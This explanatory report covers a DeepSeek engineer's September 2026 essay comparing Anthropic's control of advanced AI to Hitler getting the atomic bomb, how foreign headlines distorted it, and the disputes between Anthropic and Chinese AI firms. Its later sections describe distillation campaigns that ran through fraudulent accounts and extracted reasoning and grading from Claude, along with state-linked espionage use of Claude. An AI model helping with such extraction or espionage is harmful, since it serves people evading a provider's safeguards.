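# A DeepSeek developer's comparison of Anthropic to Hitler with nuclear weapons (September 2026)

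## Who wrote the remark, and the two companies it concerns

On 14 September 2026 Liu Shengyu (刘胜与), an engineer at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, published a personal essay on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app that also carries public blogs. Its title means "I Have to Bury My Talent in Yesterday". Liu writes by hand some of the code that makes DeepSeek's models run fast. He expects AI to match him at this within a year, and most of the essay is a farewell to the craft. Near the end he discussed who should hold the most capable AI. In one sentence he compared control of it by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. That remark drew headlines outside China.

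### Liu Shengyu

Liu entered Peking University in 2021 to study information and computational science. According to *Liu Shengyu*, a short profile by the university's supercomputing team, PKUSC, he joined the team in the spring of his first year, became captain and represented it at SC23, a large 2023 supercomputing conference where student teams compete. Long 龙 writes in *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏：《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》* that he was in the Turing class, a selective computer science programme, and joined DeepSeek in April 2025. He works in Hangzhou, according to DoNews' *“我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧*. As a student he had worked on DistServe, a system for running language models that uses one group of chips to process a user's text and another to generate the answer.

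At DeepSeek, Liu writes kernels, the small, highly tuned programs that each carry out one step of a model's computation on a chip. He wrote the main attention kernel of V4.1, the model DeepSeek released four days before his essay appeared. In the essay's only footnote, he credits colleagues and their AI agents with writing a neighbouring component, the indexer. The business site Huxiu reprinted the essay with his permission as *我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天* (2026).

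Journalists were less careful about his role. The headline of iFeng's *DeepSeek算子负责人：《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》* (2026) calls him DeepSeek's head of kernels. Siyue 四月 (2026), in *刚写完V4.1主算子就要“转业”？*, says he was deeply involved in DeepGEMM, a kernel library that DeepSeek published in February 2025, two months before the date Long gives for his arrival. He may well have contributed as a student, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on the new model, cites DeepGEMM under five names, none of them Liu. The report credits FlashMLA, DeepSeek's library of attention kernels, to two people, one of them an "S. Liu" who is very probably him.

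Liu is an engineer, neither an executive nor a spokesman. The technical report lists him alphabetically among about 465 research and engineering staff, a list that also includes the company's founder, without a title. Yang 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 刘胜与 《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》文章引热议*, reports Liu's statement that the essay gave his personal view, not his employer's. He is an expert on kernels and on how quickly AI is learning to write them, but nothing in his career gives him inside knowledge of Anthropic.

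### What a kernel does

A language model is a long series of arithmetic steps, and most models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The kernel for a given step determines how the chip carries it out. Without changing what the answer should be, the kernel's author can change the order of the work and, most importantly, how often the chip fetches numbers from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

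Suppose one step doubles a million numbers and the next adds one to each. With a separate kernel for each step, the chip reads a million numbers, writes a million results, reads those back and writes a million more, for a total of four million transfers. A single kernel that does both steps before writing anything back gives the same answer with two million. DeepSeek's engineers did something similar in V4.1, where one kernel replaced four and halved the memory traffic in that part of the model, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. DoNews notes that even for a single multiplication of two tables of numbers, cutting the tables into different blocks or reading memory in a different order can change the speed several-fold.

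In the attention step, the model computes how much the earlier tokens (words or fragments of words) bear on each new one, using stored data about them. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text, so just reading it becomes a burden on long documents. To reduce that burden, the indexer in V4.1 uses little compute to select the earlier tokens that seem to matter most. The main attention kernel, which Liu wrote, then does the full calculation on only those tokens.

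The calculation recurs in nearly all of the model's 40 layers for every token, so small savings add up. A GPU costs its owner the same per hour however efficient its code is. If attention took, for illustration, 40 per cent of a model's running time, a kernel that computed it twice as fast would cut the total time by 20 per cent, and the same chips could serve a quarter more requests. Training benefits too, because the model runs through the same steps on an enormous amount of text (45 trillion tokens for V4.1). The developer can then spend less on the training run or afford a larger one.

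It is harder to say how much of V4.1's speed is due to Liu. DoNews credits his kernel with a large part of it. The technical report's summary attributes most of the savings to the model's design, which many people worked on, but a design of this kind saves little until someone writes kernels that exploit it. There is little doubt about Liu's skill. In a follow-up post, which 龙 reprints in part, he recalled the pleasure of beating FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, and the kernels of NVIDIA, which makes the chips.

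### DeepSeek and V4.1 Flash

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by Liang Wenfeng. In 2021, Liang began buying thousands of NVIDIA processors as a side project, according to Fortune (2025). One business partner recalled that nobody took him seriously when he talked about a 10,000-chip cluster. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023. It now has several hundred employees, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek“推倒重来”*, and Fortune (2026) described it as an exception to the long working hours customary in Chinese technology companies.

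DeepSeek aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translated interview with Liang, connects that aim to the company's research strategy and its preference for giving models away. DeepSeek publishes its models with open weights. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. Once they are public, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. When V4 came out in April 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described it as free for anyone to download, use and modify (CFR 2026). Liu and most journalists call this "open source", a looser term, since a developer can release the weights and still keep the training data private.

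V4.1 Flash followed on 10 September. DeepSeek (2026) introduced it as the smallest member of a new family, with a larger V4.1 Pro still to come, so the "V4.1" in Liu's essay is the Flash model. It has 552 billion parameters. According to DeepSeek's announcement, 8 billion of these are active (used to compute any one token) while the model processes its input, and 16 billion while it produces output. The two figures have caused some confusion. Song 송 (2026), in *딥시크 V4.1 플래시, 5520억 파라미터 중 160억만 깨워 캐시 4분의 1로 압축*, gives 16 billion in the headline and 8 billion in the line beneath it. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, by the maintainers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, gives the same figures as DeepSeek and lists a further 196 billion parameters in a separate lookup memory called Engram.

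Two features of the design explain these numbers. V4.1 Flash is a mixture of experts, meaning each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters and only a few of them run for a given token. Also, the first 20 of its 40 layers process the incoming text, and the second 20 work from the result when the model writes its answer, so most of the input doesn't have to pass through the full second half. This suits agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by using tools, because they take in far more text than they produce. TMTPost cites research that found 154 tokens of input for each token of output in programming work.

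The KV cache also shrank, from 3,514 bytes per token in V4 Flash to 890 in V4.1 Flash, according to 송's figures. For a text of a million tokens, the longest the model accepts, the cache takes about 0.9 gigabytes instead of 3.5.

DeepSeek does not have the leading model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* states that the company's model matches closed frontier models, the most capable at a given time, on the vast majority of benchmarks but trails them on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. The paper's test results, as 송 reports them, put the model ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on one programming benchmark (74.2 to 74.0) and behind it on a harder test of command-line work. The outside evaluator Artificial Analysis scored V4.1 Flash at about 40 on its general index, where the two best models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 53.

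### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, previously OpenAI's vice president of research and now Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president. They set it up as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must legally weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term benefit of humanity.

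Anthropic's leaders believe the technology they build could be among the most dangerous in history. They build it anyway because they think powerful AI is coming whatever they do, and that it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than to leave the place to others. This reasoning requires Anthropic to stay near the front. Admirers consider it a sober reading of the situation. Critics point out that the same argument would justify almost any amount of racing, and that it suits a company with a great deal to gain. In mid-September DoNews, citing foreign press reports, wrote that Anthropic might list on the stock market as early as October at a value above two trillion dollars.

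The Claude models are closed. Customers use them through Anthropic's apps or connect to them from their own software over the internet, but never receive the weights. Anthropic can therefore refuse a customer, block a use it considers dangerous or withdraw a model. DeepSeek can do the same on its own servers, but it can't control a copy of V4.1 Flash that somebody has already downloaded. Liu objects to a company he does not trust having that kind of control. Anthropic defends this control by arguing that some capabilities are too dangerous to give to everyone.

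Much of the friction between the companies concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to one model, usually a stronger one, and trains another model on the answers. The method is common and often legitimate, for instance when a company makes a small, cheap version of its own large model. It becomes contentious when the stronger model belongs to a competitor who forbids the practice, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in this way.

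The other sore point is export controls, the US rules that limit the sale to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Liang bought his first processors before the rules existed, but his company now has to find much of its computing power elsewhere. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, was expected to produce 750,000 chips in 2026 for all of China's AI companies, and that Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years and was "basically unsolvable" for now. It also reports that OpenAI planned to devote around eight times DeepSeek's total effective computing power to a single project, an automated research assistant. Faster kernels partly make up for the chips DeepSeek cannot buy.

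## What Liu wrote and how the headlines changed it

Liu wrote a farewell to his craft, but much of the foreign press treated it as an essay about Anthropic. One Korean newspaper described him as a "Chinese CEO" who had likened Anthropic's control of AI to Hitler getting the bomb.

### The essay in order

IT Home (2026), in *DeepSeek 刘胜与 《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》文章引热议 回应称不代表公司立场*, follows the whole essay closely. Liu first describes how quickly AI has improved at his own job. A year earlier it was an assistant that could look up documentation, read code and find bugs. Now it can read a kernel in every form used on an NVIDIA chip: CUDA, which programmers write; PTX, an intermediate form; and SASS, the instructions the chip executes. It can also use specialist tools to measure how long the chip stalls at each instruction, often while waiting for data from memory, which shows where the kernel is losing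 time. An AI that can find these stalls and rewrite the code around them can do a good part of a kernel engineer's work unaided.

Liu thinks scheduling will go the same way. A kernel's schedule sets the order in which the parts of the work run, so that the chip sits idle as little as possible. He expects AI to learn to devise schedules, compare their speed, write the code and tune it. Scheduling is the part he likes best, according to Lai 赖 (2026) in *“不希望Anthropic掌握最先进的人工智能”，DeepSeek工程师回应爆火长文*, a report for the Chinese news site Guancha. He also enjoyed writing code line by line, as he mostly had to before AI agents arrived.

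Liu thinks AI will most likely match or pass him in another six months or a year, between March and September 2027. He is extrapolating from a single year, though he observed that year firsthand.

Liu sees the irony that improving his kernels hastens his own replacement, because faster kernels let DeepSeek's models train and run faster, and so improve faster. He continues partly because he enjoys it. Speeding up a kernel feels to him like beating a personal record in speedrunning, where players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. The more important reason, he says, is that other companies' models would advance and replace him even if he stopped.

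Liu expects to move into a different line of work (*zhuanye*, 转业), which he distinguishes from losing his job (*shiye*, 失业). In the ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates his name for the new occupation as "mecha pilot". A mecha is a giant robot in Japanese comics and cartoons, usually controlled by a human, and Liu would steer AI agents in much the same way. He would keep his income but might never again do the work he loved.

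Liu then turns from his own career to students. AI can finish a lab exercise or a programming assignment in minutes, for a few cents, when a student would need hours, so students may stop putting in the hours. The point of these assignments was practice, and the finished work was never worth much to anyone. According to Lai, Liu fears that students will become worse at organising code, designing systems, thinking in abstractions and anticipating what a program will have to do later. A mecha pilot would presumably need all of these abilities, and it isn't clear where the next generation of pilots would learn them. Liu doesn't claim to know. He writes that he is no expert in history or sociology and offers this part of the essay as personal reflection.

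The same caveat applies to the passage on society, where he imagines, half jokingly, AI leading either to communism with plenty for all or to the world of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game in which corporations run a brutal city. In Zhang's translation, he cuts short his description of communism for fear that more wouldn't pass the censors, and he teases readers to guess which future they would get if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever. He then says that the most capable AI should go to everyone, openly and cheaply. The Hitler comparison comes next, in the second-to-last paragraph, and after it he explains that this is why he chose DeepSeek and stayed.

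The comparison of Anthropic to Hitler takes up 26 Chinese characters of a long essay. IT Home's summary leaves it out, which doesn't affect the summary's account of kernels, careers and the arms race.

### The remark, clause by clause

In Chinese, the remark is part of one long sentence, which Lai quotes in full and Zhang splits into three. The table shows Zhang's translation beside a more literal one.

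| Chinese | Word for word | Published translation |
|---|---|---|
| 我不信任 Anthropic 或者 OpenAI 能这样做 | I don't trust that Anthropic or OpenAI can do this | "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that" |
| 特别是不希望 Anthropic 掌握最先进的人工智能或 AGI | in particular, I don't wish Anthropic to master the most advanced AI or AGI | "I especially don't want Anthropic controlling the most advanced artificial intelligence or AGI" |
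| 夸张点说 | exaggerating a little | "To put it dramatically" |
| 其严重性不亚于 | its seriousness is no less than | "the severity of that would be no less than" |
| 让希特勒先于盟军掌握原子弹技术 | letting Hitler master atomic-bomb technology before the Allies | "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies" |

When Liu says he doesn't trust OpenAI and Anthropic to do "this", he is referring to his previous sentence, about supplying the most capable AI to everyone, openly and cheaply. So his distrust is fairly narrow, in that he doubts they will share. This is hardly controversial as a description of how they do business, because both sell access to their best models and keep the weights to themselves.

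Liu then singles out Anthropic without giving a reason in this passage. It can't be that Anthropic's models are closed, because OpenAI's best models are just as closed. Zhang suggests that Liu probably saw the comparison as a fair rebuke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, given what Amodei has said about the Chinese system. This is a guess about Liu's motives, but some grievance of this kind is needed to explain why he compares Anthropic to Hitler and only distrusts OpenAI.

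Liu uses the verb *zhangwo* (掌握) twice, once for Anthropic and AI and once for Hitler and the bomb. It can mean mastering a technology or having something firmly in one's hands. Zhang translates it first as "controlling" and then as "get", which is good English but loses the parallel. In the Chinese, Hitler masters atomic-bomb *technology*. Liu is writing about who gains command of a powerful technology, and who gains it first.

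Liu's hedge is stronger in Chinese than in Zhang's English. A person can put something dramatically and still mean every word, but in Chinese Liu says he is exaggerating, which concedes that the comparison goes too far if taken literally. He doesn't say how far. The hedge applies only to the comparison. Earlier in the sentence he says that he distrusts both companies and doesn't want Anthropic to have the most advanced AI, and there is no reason to think he was exaggerating about either.

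Liu's remark, which he hedged, compares the seriousness of two possible events. He calls the seriousness of Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI "no less than" that of Hitler getting the bomb first. A hurried reader could also conclude that Liu thinks Anthropic resembles Hitler or already holds such power, but the text supports neither reading.

The resemblance between Anthropic and Hitler is a little harder to dismiss than the grammar suggests. If neutral Switzerland had built the first atomic bomb, nobody would use that as a byword for catastrophe. Liu's comparison gets its force from Hitler, who is about the worst owner he could have picked. Liu need not believe that Anthropic's leaders want conquest or murder, but he does have to believe that they would be dangerous people to entrust with great power. He almost certainly knew how Hitler's name would sound, and a reader at Anthropic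 who took offence would not be misreading him.

The evidence that Liu thinks Anthropic already holds this power is much weaker. He writes about something he does not want to happen, and just before that he asks readers about control that lasts forever. When the essay appeared, Anthropic's best model was tied with OpenAI's for first place on Artificial Analysis's general index. If having a model of that rank were the catastrophe, it would already have happened at both companies.

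### From WeChat to the headlines

The remark reached Korea by more than one route. At 8:33 a.m. Seoul time on 16 September, the news agency Newspim (2026) reported the essay in *"앤스로픽, 핵무기 가진 히틀러" 中 딥시크 개발자 경고*, crediting the Hong Kong newspaper Ming Pao. The headline means "'Anthropic, Hitler with nuclear weapons', Chinese DeepSeek developer warns". The quotation marks present the phrase as Liu's, but he didn't write it. The headline turns his conditional claim about seriousness into two claims he didn't make, that Anthropic is Hitler and that it has nuclear weapons. It also drops his hedge and his mention of the Allies. It is unclear whether Newspim or Ming Pao coined the phrase. The article itself begins far more soberly, with Liu's warning that a few big technology companies could monopolise resources and his case for open AI.

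Less than two hours later, ZDNet Korea published Jang 장 (2026), *[AI는 지금] 中 딥시크 개발자 "앤트로픽 AI 독점, 나치 핵무기 선점과 같아"*. Jang credited the South China Morning Post, Hong Kong's English-language daily. The headline quotes Liu as saying that an Anthropic monopoly on AI is "the same as" the Nazis getting nuclear weapons first. The wording isn't his either, and it also leaves out his hedge, but it still compares one event with another.

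The Korean site Wikitree published Song 송 (2026), *딥시크 V4.1 개발자 류성위, 앤트로픽 AGI 독점을 히틀러 원자탄 선점에 비유*, before both articles. It appeared at 1:04 that morning, seven and a half hours before Newspim's article, so the remark did not enter the Korean press through Newspim alone. Song described the comparison as aimed at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Liu distrusts both companies, but he invokes Hitler only for Anthropic. Song also wrote that Liu said he was *afraid* of Anthropic having the most advanced AI, but in the Chinese Liu says only that he doesn't want it.

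Several of these reports use the word "monopoly", which isn't in Liu's remark. It is a fair enough paraphrase, because Liu had just asked readers to imagine Anthropic in control forever, and if Hitler had got the bomb before the Allies, nobody else would have had one for a time.

The Financial News, a Korean business paper, made the most careless mistake. It called Liu a "Chinese CEO" in the headline of Lee 이 (2026), *"앤트로픽의 AI 장악은 히틀러의 원자탄 선점"이라고 직격탄 날린 중국 CEO*, although Lee correctly called him a developer in the article. A chief executive speaks for a company, so anyone who read only the headline would reasonably have taken the remark for corporate policy.

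Lee's article also leaves the hedge "to exaggerate a little" out of the quotation. The hedge appears in Park 박 (2026), *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"*, which the site iNews24 published eleven minutes earlier. The two quotations are otherwise almost identical in Korean, down to the same explanation of AGI in brackets, so the reporters were probably working from a single translation. Most likely somebody at the Financial News cut the phrase and left the quotation marks in place.

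The shared translation renders *zhangwo* as *jangak* (장악), the Korean word that comes from the same two Chinese characters. In modern Korean, *jangak* suggests seizing control or dominating, and it has lost the milder Chinese sense of mastering a technology. The translation therefore makes Anthropic sound more like a conqueror than Liu did.

Park kept the hedge but badly misrepresented Liu's view of DeepSeek. In the article, Liu warns of dystopia if a few technology companies "such as DeepSeek" control AI's resources, but Liu had presented DeepSeek as a way to steer the world away from that future.

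The Russian site SecurityLab (2026) gave one of the better readings of Liu's comparison in *Гитлер с атомной бомбой*, despite one of the worst headlines. The full headline translates as "Hitler with an atomic bomb. That's how DeepSeek described a monopoly on AI", which attributes an engineer's opinion to the company. The article corrects this and adds that Liu did not claim Anthropic acts like the Nazi regime. It explains that he was comparing the concentration of an extremely powerful technology with one side's possession of nuclear weapons. That is right about the grammar but slightly too kind to Liu, because the side he named was Nazi Germany.

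SecurityLab had weaker grounds for presenting the essay as an attack on proposals to slow AI development. None of the passages that Lai, Zhang and IT Home quote from the essay mentions Amodei's proposal to do so, though he had published it two days before and it is natural to read the two texts together. SecurityLab's article even links to Liu's WeChat post as the source for one of Amodei's arguments.

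On 17 September, the Spanish-language service of the Russian state broadcaster RT (2026) left Hitler out of its headline and described Liu as warning of the danger of an AI monopoly in the United States. In the passage at issue, Liu names two American companies but no country.

Some Chinese outlets had already left out the remark about Hitler. IT Home reported Liu's distrust of the two companies and his particular objection to Anthropic, then moved on to his reasons for staying at DeepSeek without marking the omission. Yang did the same for DoNews. Lai, by contrast, opened the Guancha report with the remark, including its hedge.

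The reports also disagree about the date. Lai, IT Home, Yang, Lee and Park give 14 September, while Zhang gives the 13th. Time zones may explain the difference, since a post made in Hangzhou on the morning of the 14th would have appeared in the United States on the evening of the 13th.

### The note of 15 September

Liu tried to correct the emphasis before any of these foreign headlines appeared. On the evening of 15 September he published a supplementary note, which the Chinese business site TMTPost reported at 23:05 in *DeepSeek工程师刘胜与*. TMTPost's report came about an hour before Song's article, allowing for the time difference.

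Liu explained that he had written the essay to say goodbye to the time when he wrote kernels by hand, not to express anxiety about unemployment, and still less to stress how open DeepSeek is or how unlikeable Anthropic is. His wording still takes for granted that Anthropic is unlikeable.

According to Lai, he also called the last part of the essay *suisuinian* (碎碎念), or muttered rambling, and said it was not the main point. IT Home reports that he attached his disclaimer, that the view was his own and not his employer's, to the second-to-last paragraph, while Yang reports that it covered the whole essay. IT Home's account would mean that Liu knew which paragraph he needed to separate from his employer. None of these reports mentions a retraction, and Zhang found the essay still on his WeChat blog on 18 September.

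The rest of the note returns to kernels. Liu imagines that writing them by hand, and perhaps programming in general, will one day be a pastime. He points out that hardly anyone hunts with a javelin any more, but people still throw it in competitions. Lee quotes him as certain that AI will keep getting stronger, with physical AI and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI) still to come. He is fairly optimistic about his own place in that future, but pessimistic about whether people will still be able to settle down and do one thing properly. He says he will keep writing kernels and bringing in AI agents to help him.

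## Anthropic's stance towards China and DeepSeek

Liu gave no reason for singling out Anthropic, but a DeepSeek engineer could have had several. Anthropic's chief executive had argued since at least January 2025 for keeping advanced chips out of China. The company had also barred Chinese-owned firms from using Claude and had twice accused DeepSeek by name of copying its models. The second accusation came on 10 September 2026, the day DeepSeek released V4.1 and four days before Liu's essay.

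Anthropic claims that democracies should lead in AI, that the Chinese state would use Claude for spying and repression, and that Chinese competitors are copying its product. It tends not to separate these claims, but each needs its own evidence, because someone could believe that DeepSeek copied Claude and still not want the United States to dominate AI.

### The case for an American lead

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It came close to the best American models at what seemed a tiny cost, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17 per cent. Many people took this as proof that export controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls mattered more than ever.

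He thought DeepSeek's savings were real but unsurprising. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, was a factor of two behind the best American models. On those figures, a model like V3 should cost about an eighth as much to train as the American models of a year earlier, and he doubted that DeepSeek had saved even that much.

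Amodei argued that cheaper training would not reduce the need for chips either, because companies put whatever they save into smarter models. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and Amodei feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses and pull ahead. If China didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they might make their lead last because AI can help to build better AI.

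Amodei wanted to stop China from winning, but he also hoped for a lasting American lead, and Anthropic would be one of the few companies whose models provided it. Liu was exaggerating when he asked readers to imagine Anthropic in control forever, but Amodei had already raised the possibility of a lead that might not end in his article. The technology news site 404 Media read the article as an ultimatum, a choice between an all-powerful American AI and an all-powerful Chinese one. Amodei did consider a world of rough parity, but he expected it to be unstable, which leaves much the same choice.

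He called DeepSeek's staff "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology" and did not regard them as adversaries. He was concerned that they answered to an authoritarian government that had violated human rights and behaved aggressively abroad. In a footnote he wrote that everyone, including China, should share in AI's benefits for science and medicine, and that he wanted only to prevent military dominance. A DeepSeek engineer could appreciate these remarks and still notice that the policy did not depend on his character.

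Amodei's further reason, given in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, was that an American lead would give developers some room to be careful. Opponents of AI safety laws argue that China will jump ahead if America slows down, and he called that argument "absolutely correct". He returned to this problem in his essay of 12 September 2026.

The part of the strategic claim about chips has held up fairly well. DeepSeek still trails the best American models, and its founder thinks the chip shortage will last for years. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) makes the opposite case, that scarcity pushes Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently while American companies lose sales. Liu's kernels are a good example of that efficiency. But DeepSeek publishes much of what it learns, and a competitor with more chips can apply the same methods, so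 efficiency alone is unlikely to close the gap.

*Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, a post on Substack, accuses Amodei of contradicting himself. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not much of a threat but that America must stop China from matching it, and that export controls worked but that DeepSeek probably had smuggled chips. The first two claims are consistent, since a company can be a minor threat today because it is short of chips. The smuggling is harder to reconcile with his claim that the controls worked, though he thought that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but not a hundred billion, and that a million chips might be physically hard to move.

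*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is 750,000 to a million chips. Part of the evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so the gap suggests that servers passed through third countries. Some of these are ordinary servers, but those linked to Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is the price of an AI server.

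The rest of the strategic claim, that democracies would use such power better, is a judgement about political systems that chip counts cannot settle.

### Shutting out Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic refused to sell Claude in China, and on 4 September 2025 it also stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere else in the world. The rule covers any firm more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country where Anthropic does not sell. For example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore lost access even if it had done nothing wrong.

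Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives mainly security reasons for the restrictions. Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer. A subsidiary might use Claude to build something that ends up serving the military. Anthropic was already raising a commercial concern as well, that such firms could distil its models and compete with American and allied technology companies.

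OpenAI had blocked access from China in 2024, so Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) goes too far in describing the rule as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. Anthropic's rule was new in basing its restrictions on ownership. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

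Evidence for the security claim soon followed. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude for espionage, which it described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), described more cases. In one, somebody used Claude to gather public information on an American microwave weapon for destroying drone swarms, and to draft briefings for senior leaders of the Communist Party, the military or state security. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), the report also describes a Chinese religious affairs intelligence office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that once required many teams of analysts.

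The case of one group in Changsha is less clear. Anthropic calls its work a "sustained espionage operation". The group's AI agents searched security products for unknown flaws, scouted foreign government networks, and took citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian agency. But two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for hacking jobs at a security company. Anthropic also reports that all of the group's hands-on break-ins targeted victims inside China, which is odd for foreign espionage and hard to reconcile with the stolen Southeast Asian records. The students may have been working for the state, but they may also have been building a portfolio to help them get jobs.

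The evidence that people working for the Chinese state misuse Claude is generally good, though nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, which alone can see the accounts. The same report describes Russian, Iranian and Malian cases, so the problem isn't unique to China. Many of the users working for the Chinese state reached Claude through resellers, which shows the limits of a ban. Their cases justify turning away Chinese intelligence officers, but are weaker grounds for treating every company with a Chinese majority owner as a possible arm of the state. That policy rests more on what Chinese law permits than on anything most of those companies have done.

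### The distillation dispute

#### February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Headlines repeated these totals, but DeepSeek accounted for only roughly 1 per cent of the exchanges, or over 150,000. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million and Moonshot for over 3.4 million.

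The content of DeepSeek's prompts matters more than their number. Some had Claude take a finished answer and write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to it. Training another model on such reasoning can teach it how to approach a problem as well as what to answer. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones, and DeepSeek was using Claude as that scoring system. DeepSeek also asked for harmless ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought this was probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from such topics.

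Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek through details attached to their requests. According to the law and security journal Just Security, OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. This gives Anthropic's claim some support, though OpenAI, like Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek and has an interest in the matter.

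According to its R1 paper, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 to train several smaller models to reason. Judging by that figure, 150,000 exchanges could noticeably improve a model but could hardly account for all of its ability.

Anthropic also argued that people wrongly took the rapid progress of Chinese models as a sign that export controls didn't work, when that progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It did not say how large a part. It added that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, which made the controls more necessary. This is partly right, since a company needs chips to train on what it has collected. But it needs fewer than it would to develop the same abilities independently, which is why companies distil. The argument is also suspiciously hard to disprove, because Anthropic could cite any lag in Chinese models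 as evidence that the controls work and any catching up as evidence of copying.

#### The objection from Anthropic's own training data

Anthropic was in an awkward position to complain, because authors had sued it for using their books without permission. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that the exception did not cover the millions of pirated books Anthropic had downloaded to keep in a central library. That September, the month of its new rule on Chinese ownership, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle the case.

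The objection is stronger than a simple charge of hypocrisy. Anthropic had successfully argued that a developer may train a model on other people's writing without their permission, so it is hard for the company to maintain that learning from Claude's writing is theft in itself. It can still reasonably complain that the Chinese companies got the material by using false identities and breaching terms they had accepted. That is quite close to the authors' complaint about the pirated library, which Anthropic paid to settle. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation against the Chinese companies as a violation of "corporate law", but Anthropic's post alleged breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

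#### Washington and Beijing

The dispute became one between governments in July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3 model. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (2026) reports the exchange in its Chinese service. Kratsios said that Moonshot had built an elaborate internal system for distilling American models and kept changing how it accessed them to avoid detection. He also said that it had bought servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had probably trained its models on them in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of imposing financial sanctions on offending companies or placing them on the Entity List, which would cut them off from much American technology.

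Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation and attributed it to original changes to the model's architecture. Anthropic's later evidence supports Kratsios only in part. In September, Anthropic described extensive distillation by Moonshot but said the campaigns it had attributed to the company targeted its Opus models. It said a different Chinese company, Zhipu, had targeted Fable for its hacking skills and gave up when Anthropic's safeguards hindered it.

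On 27 July China's commerce ministry replied that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models too. It called the American accusations groundless, a double standard and typical "AI hegemonism". In Deutsche Welle's account of the statement, the ministry named no company. The charge is still plausible, because anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and train on its output. But DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation, so an American company that distils R1 has DeepSeek's permission, whereas Anthropic forbids competitors to distil Claude. The ministry would have had a stronger argument if it had said that American companies benefit from Chinese openness and offer little openness in return.

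On 30 August, the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (2026) published an essay asking how a company convinced that it was saving humanity had become synonymous with "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony". The surveillance charge referred to a warning from China's industry ministry that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send users' location and identity details to remote servers without their consent. Anthropic does look for accounts operating from China and sometimes demands proof of identity, so the ministry may partly have been describing how Anthropic enforces its ban.

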